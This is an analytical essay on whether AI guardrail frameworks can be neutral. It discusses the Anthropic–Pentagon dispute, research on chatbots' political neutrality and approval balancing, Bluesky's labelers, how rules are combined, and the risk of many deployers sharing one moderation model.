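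No later ruling has resolved the conflict. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

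### What kind of limits were these?

A toolmaker might say that it fixes only the limits the law requires. The Pentagon turned that argument against suppliers, saying that they may fix no others. Its position has democratic appeal, since voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's managers. Its weakness is that legislatures often act slowly. If Anthropic is right that surveillance law hasn't caught up with AI, the law permits uses that no legislature considered.

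Neither limit had the kind of agreement that supports a ban on child abuse images. The D.C. Circuit lists briefs supporting Anthropic from Catholic moral theologians, the ACLU, retired senior officers, industry associations and employees of OpenAI and Google. Although this range of support looks a little like an overlapping consensus, in which groups with different beliefs reach the same conclusion, the briefs are better evidence of support for Anthropic's freedom to refuse than for the two limits. A trade association, for example, can oppose blacklisting a supplier without having any view on autonomous weapons.

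The argument from standing has some force here, because people who know that the government may be monitoring everything they write are less free to practise an unpopular religion or organise against those in power. They also had no part in the contract, so they couldn't protect themselves by choosing another vendor. But a defender of the Pentagon can answer that surveillance may prevent attacks, that the law already protects citizens, and that an autonomous weapon might save a soldier's life. People who accept everyone's equal standing can disagree about these questions of justice and fact.

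Anthropic's seven hard constraints include a ban on helping to make weapons of mass destruction, but they don't name autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon found Anthropic's limits too strict, but some critics, including human rights scholars, consider them too weak and want a longer list of hard constraints. A comment from the University of Oxford (2026) calls for strong human rights safeguards in the constitution and mentions that the American military used Claude for targeting in its war in Iran.

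Anthropic could still be entitled to insist on its two limits. The Pentagon had other suppliers and, as Lin noted, was free to choose one. A company whose customers have alternatives doesn't owe them neutrality, just as the Catholic publisher doesn't owe it to Methodists. Anthropic was also open about its terms, so the Pentagon knew what it was refusing. The same limits would be harder to justify in a guardrail framework that every ministry and company depended on, because those deployers couldn't go elsewhere.

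In this case the deployer had more power than the developer. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, a hospital or a church that wanted strict limits on surveillance might find no large developer still willing to offer them.

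## Which designs come closest to neutrality?

Some designs require the toolmaker to make far fewer value choices than others, but no design avoids them all, since even a ban on child abuse images needs a justification.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) make a similar concession about chatbots in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, arguing that no AI system can be impartial between all political viewpoints. They say the ideal of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance, the midpoint between left and right is also a position, and staying silent helps whichever side is stronger. Developers also train models on data that people selected and rated, often with biases they hadn't noticed. But the researchers accept Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so they propose ways to get closer to it.

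The point about tolerance is an objection only to the upstream conception, which requires neutrality to rest on no values. Fisher and colleagues allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept tolerance as its basis. They add that nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions or foresee every consequence, which is another reason to rely mainly on the treatment test.

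### Eight approximations

Four of their techniques apply to a single answer, three to a whole AI system and one to the market. The last column of the table below gives each technique's nearest equivalent for a guardrail.

| Technique | What happens | Main drawback | In a guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | People may not learn something they need, such as their rights | Block the message |
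| Avoidance | It says something related without answering | Confusing, and a stray fact can look like an endorsement | Show a stock reply |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Long answers, and someone decides what is reasonable | None |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels it | A labelled bias can still persuade | Tell the user whose rule blocked the answer |
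| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and topics alike | Ignores what individuals want | Be equally accurate for every deployer |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's outlook | Reinforces what people already think | Apply each deployer's policy |
| System transparency | The developer documents the system's leanings | The leanings remain | Publish error rates |
| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leanings compete | Some outlooks can't afford to compete | Offer guardrails from several developers |

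A guardrail can refuse or avoid a question by itself, but it can't write an answer that presents several views. Refusals that fall mostly on one side can make a system biased, even if each refusal looks harmless.

Reflective and uniform neutrality conflict in a chatbot but are compatible in a guardrail. Fisher and colleagues define uniform neutrality as *M*(*x*|*K*) ≈ *M*(*x*|*L*), meaning that a system *M* responds to an input *x* in much the same way whether the user's details are *K* or *L*. A guardrail shouldn't be uniform in its verdicts for the school and the charity, because they want opposite ones. Its verdicts should match each deployer's policy (reflective neutrality), while its error rates should be about the same for both (uniform neutrality).

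To find out which techniques chatbots already used, the researchers sent ten models more than 7,000 prompts about American politics. They used a decision tree to determine how a model should respond to each prompt. For example, it should directly answer a question about how to register to vote, but give several viewpoints on an opinion question about gun control. When asked for political opinions, GPT-4o gave several viewpoints 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98%. DeepSeek's R1 gave several viewpoints 69% of the time and took a side without saying so 21% of the time.

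Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on this research, concludes that open models show more political bias overall, but its results are mixed. On questions about human rights, two versions of Google's closed Gemini model took a side without labelling it 17% and 19% of the time. The open Llama model did so 21% of the time, but two other open models, OLMo and Qwen, never did. GPT-4o classified all the responses, and human raters agreed with only half of its classifications in a small sample of the human rights answers. The percentages seem to be based on about 150 opinion questions and 17 conspiracy theories, not thousands of separate prompts.

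The decision tree contains a moral choice of its own. Claude gave several viewpoints on 69% of the human rights questions. The researchers counted this against it because they wanted direct answers on human rights, which they had decided were not a matter of debate. Most liberals would agree, but Saudi Arabia abstained when the United Nations voted on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, partly because it objected to the right to change one's religion.

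### Equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) defines a chatbot's answer to a controversial question as neutral if the same percentage of people on each side think it fairly includes their view, and that percentage is as high as possible. The paper calls this *maximum equal approval* and compares it to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

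Stray rejects neutrality of effects. Developers could train a chatbot never to change anyone's vote, but it would then have to hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop people from changing their minds.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, give the formal version. Let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the approval that two opposing groups give to answer *y* to question *x*. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier*, *F*(*x*), if no other answer would raise one group's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the most even one on the frontier:

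*y*\* = the answer *y* in *F*(*x*) with the smallest |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|

Without the frontier, an answer that everybody hated equally would count as neutral.

The researchers tested the idea with 7,434 Americans on 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts and generated eight answers to each. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one answer about each. Approval scores range from 0 to 1.

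| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, no special instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two-paragraph answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Approval of Grok's usual answers was just as even between the two sides, but lower on both. Balance reduced approval much more on some issues than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. One participant objected to balance on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

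Someone still has to decide which sides to include. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and give each group equal weight regardless of its size. He thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. People whose views fall outside those groups would have no say in what counts as neutral.

### From answers to verdicts

Equal approval is hard to apply to a guardrail's verdicts. Suppose a guardrail can only allow or block an explanation of condoms. If it allows the explanation, 90% of the charity's staff approve and 10% of the school's do. If it blocks it, the figures are reversed. Both verdicts are on the frontier and have a gap of 80 points, so the formula gives a tie. A chatbot can avoid this problem by adding a second paragraph to its answer, but a guardrail that can only allow or block has no equivalent option.

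The measure works better for the parts of a framework that are text. The school and the charity might both approve of a refusal message that says the app doesn't cover contraception and suggests asking a doctor or a parent. They might also agree on a description of what a category covers.

A toolmaker could also ask people from both organisations to build a policy with the framework, then rate how well the whole framework let them enforce their own rules. The ratings would measure neutrality of treatment as deployers experience it, but they couldn't replace measuring the error and effort gaps. A deployer may be happy with a guardrail whose mistakes it hasn't noticed, and people who feel strongly about a dispute tend to see even careful, balanced treatment of it as biased.

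### Several starting policies

A toolmaker could ship several starting policies instead of one default, perhaps a frank one for health services and a strict one for religious schools. The guardrail wouldn't run until the deployer picked one, so nobody would end up with a policy by doing nothing. This is evenhandedness in Patten's sense, and the school wouldn't have to write its rules from scratch.

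Each policy needs its own labelled examples, and the toolmaker has to test every policy again whenever the model changes. The toolmaker can therefore support only a few policies and has to decide which outlooks get one. Stray and colleagues mention a method that could help by grouping survey responses to find a small set of positions that best represents a population. That would be fairer than a product manager's guess. But if the toolmaker can support only five policies, an outlook shared by 3% of deployers will probably still not get one.

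The menu can also recreate a single default through its labels. If it labels the charity's policy "standard" and the school's policy "religious (strict)", most undecided deployers will choose the charity's.

### Labels from competing providers

The social network Bluesky lets outside organisations do some of its moderation. These *labelers* attach labels such as "rude" to posts, and users subscribe to the labelers they want (Bluesky, 2024). For each label, a user can hide the post, show it behind a warning or ignore the label. Blacksky, a community created by and for Black users, runs a labeler with its own categories, including anti-Black harassment. PICS had allowed rival labels in the 1990s, but Bluesky also gives away the software for running a labeler and shows the labels in a popular app.

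Bluesky keeps some labels for itself. Its app uses the AT Protocol, an open standard that other apps can use. According to AT Protocol's *Labels*, labelers can invent labels and redefine most of the shared ones, but not those that start with an exclamation mark. For example, the label "!hide" removes a post from listings and puts it behind a warning that nobody can click through, and users can't change what the label does.

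They can't turn off Bluesky's own labeler in its app either. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that Bluesky also runs labelers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with national rules. These apply automatically to anyone who connects from those countries and have no settings to adjust. Three of the five have issued labels.

Bluesky has fixed limits, but people can avoid them by switching to another app on the same network. Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* (2025) apply only to its own app, and another app can choose different labelers. This option is more useful to a programmer who can build an app than to someone who just wants different rules.

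The shared labels contain value judgements as well. People can label their own posts only with shared labels, several of which cover sex and nudity, but none of which covers blasphemy or immodest dress. By default, the app shows images labelled "nudity" without a warning, but shows those labelled "porn" only to adults who have turned on adult content. A family that objects to all nudity has to find and change the setting.

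Few groups have the resources to run a labeler. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) counts more than 22 million labels from Bluesky's own service between April 2023 and October 2025. Bluesky's *Labeling Services Microgrants* describes a $10,000 fund for outside labelers, enough for 20 grants of $500. The fund had stopped taking applications by 2025. People also have to find and subscribe to an outside labeler, which limits its reach.

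A guardrail framework could copy this system. The school might subscribe to a diocese's labels for contraception and a child-safety charity's labels for grooming. But a pupil's question to a tutor is private and needs a verdict within seconds, whereas Bluesky posts are public and can be labelled after they appear. The school would have to send the question to every organisation it subscribes to, unless it ran the labelers' models on its own computers.

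The deployer also needs a rule for combining labels. If each of *n* labelers wrongly flags a share *q* of harmless messages, their mistakes are independent, and the deployer blocks whatever any of them flags, then:

share wrongly blocked = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If any one of five labelers can block a message, and each is wrong 2% of the time, together they would block 9.6% of harmless messages. Requiring three of the five to agree would nearly eliminate these mistakes, but the diocese's labels would then have no effect unless two other labelers shared its view of contraception. A toolmaker that sets the combining rule therefore favors either a cautious deployer or a permissive one, much as it does when it sets a threshold.

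### Rules with a procedure for conflicts

In *AI Ethics by Design*, Šekrst, McHugh and Rodriguez Cefalù (2024) want to move ethical decisions from the toolmaker to the user. Their framework lets an organisation or an individual combine fixed patterns that catch things like phone numbers, rules written in ordinary language, and classifiers trained on the user's own examples. They criticise existing guardrails as one-size-fits-all, though two of the three work for Preamble, whose platform demonstrates the alternative.

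The proposal differs from others in how it handles conflicting rules. It represents each guardrail as a vector, an arrow whose direction stands for an ethical outlook. Two arrows of length 1 that point in opposite directions have a dot product of −1. By default the system takes a weighted average of the arrows. If they cancel out, it switches to a fixed order of priority and warns the user. It can also choose rules by context or ask a person to decide.

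Averaging works less well than this suggests. The average of two equally weighted arrows **a** and **b** has length:

√((1 + **a**·**b**) / 2)

When the dot product of two rules is −1, their compromise has a length of zero, which the proposal calls being "ethically blind". At −0.9, which the proposal treats as manageable, the length is only 0.22, so the compromise keeps less than a quarter of the strength of either rule. The proposal also doesn't explain how to turn a written rule into an arrow.

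Suppose the charity has one rule to keep conversations confidential and another to alert staff when a caller is in danger. A girl tells the chatbot that her stepfather hits her. The chatbot can't sensibly average the two rules, but if the danger rule takes priority, it alerts staff. An order of priority is therefore the more useful part of the procedure, as long as the deployer sets it.

Run-time policies have made rules in ordinary language common since 2024, so this part of the proposal no longer looks unusual. But models can still handle exceptions poorly, as the SafePyramid tests showed.

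This design also serves neutrality of treatment, but it means more work for deployers. It handles conflicts within one user's rules well enough, but "user" can mean an organisation or an individual. If the warehouse packer could add a rule that allows talk of unions, it would conflict with her employer's ban. A priority order could settle the conflict, but whoever controls that order would decide whose rule applies.

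### Categories that users govern

Deployers could also run the taxonomy themselves by proposing categories and voting on definitions. This would answer the complaint that MLCommons wrote its hazard list without a public comment period. But voting doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If 60 helplines and 40 religious schools vote as blocs under majority rule, the helplines will decide every definition.

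A better rule would require high approval from each side, as Stray's measure does. He points to Community Notes on the social network X, which infers the sides of a dispute from people's ratings. Such a rule suits shared settings, such as a default definition, because every deployer inherits them.

A veto would be a bad rule for optional categories, because the helplines could block a category for explanations of contraception even though they would never have to switch it on. Any group willing to maintain an optional category should be able to add it. Blacksky's labeler works roughly like this, since Blacksky didn't need other Bluesky users' approval to define its own labels.

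Self-government takes a lot of staff time, so it favours organisations that can send somebody to meetings. The founders also have to decide who may vote. If only deployers may vote, the employer can vote on how the guardrail treats talk of unions, but the packer can't.

### When everyone shares the same mistakes

Deployers can each choose a sensible guardrail and still produce a bad result together. In 2020 the legal scholar Evelyn Douek used the term *content cartels* for arrangements where platforms coordinate on what to remove, such as the shared database of terrorist material. She warned that these arrangements can spread errors, extend the power of the largest companies, and make decisions look more legitimate than they are, because outsiders can't tell who is responsible.

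Computer scientists study a related problem called *algorithmic monoculture*, where many organisations rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically in 2021 that employers who all adopt one hiring algorithm can make worse hires overall, even if it is more accurate than the method any of them used before. Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues (2022) measured what this does to individuals by comparing two rates:

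homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails / share expected if the systems failed independently

Suppose three helplines each wrongly block 5% of callers' questions. If their guardrails err independently, all three will wrongly block the same question only 0.0125% of the time, or once in 8,000. If they share one guardrail with the same settings, the rate is 5%, or once in 20. Homogenisation, the ratio of the two rates, is 400. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data tends to make systems fail the same people, so using three different guardrails might not help much if they were trained on the same data.

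Political restrictions can spread in the same way. The Oversight Board warns that applications built on major language models could pass on limits on speech that reflect particular governments' efforts to suppress criticism. A shared guardrail could also pass on such limits. And a phrase that gets abuse past the guardrail in one chatbot would probably work in the others that use it.

But a small deployer can seldom get an equally good guardrail of its own. The school with one IT teacher would more likely use a list of forbidden words, or nothing. Compared with such a list, the shared tool may wrongly block fewer questions at every helpline, even though its mistakes affect the same callers. Uniformity is also an advantage for limits that are justified for everyone, because someone who asks how to make nerve gas shouldn't get an answer by trying a second chatbot.

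A framework creates little of this risk if deployers share only an interface or a set of tests, and much more if they share a model or a list of verdicts. A helpline could reduce the risk by sending blocked questions to a second guardrail trained on different data and having a person review the cases where the two disagree.

### What a toolmaker could publish

Outsiders can't verify a claim of neutrality from a list of features. Fisher and colleagues suggest a *Political Nutrition Label* for AI models, which would show a system's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social issues, and describe its training data and the people who built and tested it. Different countries and languages would have separate labels. A label for a guardrail would need different contents, because it should show how well the guardrail works for deployers who disagree.

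| What to publish | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Who wrote each category and definition, and which requests they rejected | Whether some outlooks keep getting turned down |
| A sample of training examples with each annotator's label | Whether people with other values would label them differently |
| Misses and wrong flags under opposing policies, next to careful readers' errors | Whether the guardrail works worse for one side |
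| Hours needed to write and test each of those policies | Whether one side has to work harder |
| Default settings, and the share of deployers that change them | How many deployers are living with the toolmaker's choices |
| Every fixed limit, with its reason and any customers exempted | Whether the reason is neutral and the exceptions are fair |
| Results for each language | Whether some communities get a weaker product |
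| Numbered versions, with a list of verdicts that changed | Whether an update has quietly shifted a deployer's policy |
| Appeals and reversals for each category | Where end users are bearing the mistakes |

A toolmaker can't publish abuse images or a guide to evading its guardrail, but it could give vetted researchers access to sensitive examples. Deployers can report figures on appeals only if they tell people about decisions and let them object. Bluesky began to do more of this in October 2026. According to *Introducing the moderation inbox* (Rodericks, 2026), people whose posts Bluesky labelled as adult content had usually received no message. They can now see most decisions in the app and appeal there.

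Whoever designs the disclosure form has influence too. Fisher and colleagues warn that a government could abuse a compulsory label, for example by requiring developers to report how much a model supports the current leader. Civil society groups would be more independent, but they have less money and can't force anyone to take part.

Toolmakers could also train their guardrails on the published test policies and score well on those but not on others. To prevent this, outside organisations could write some of the policies and keep them private until the test. For example, an association of religious schools and a network of sexual-health charities could each write a policy, label the same few hundred chatbot answers under it, and publish the guardrail's errors under both policies side by side.
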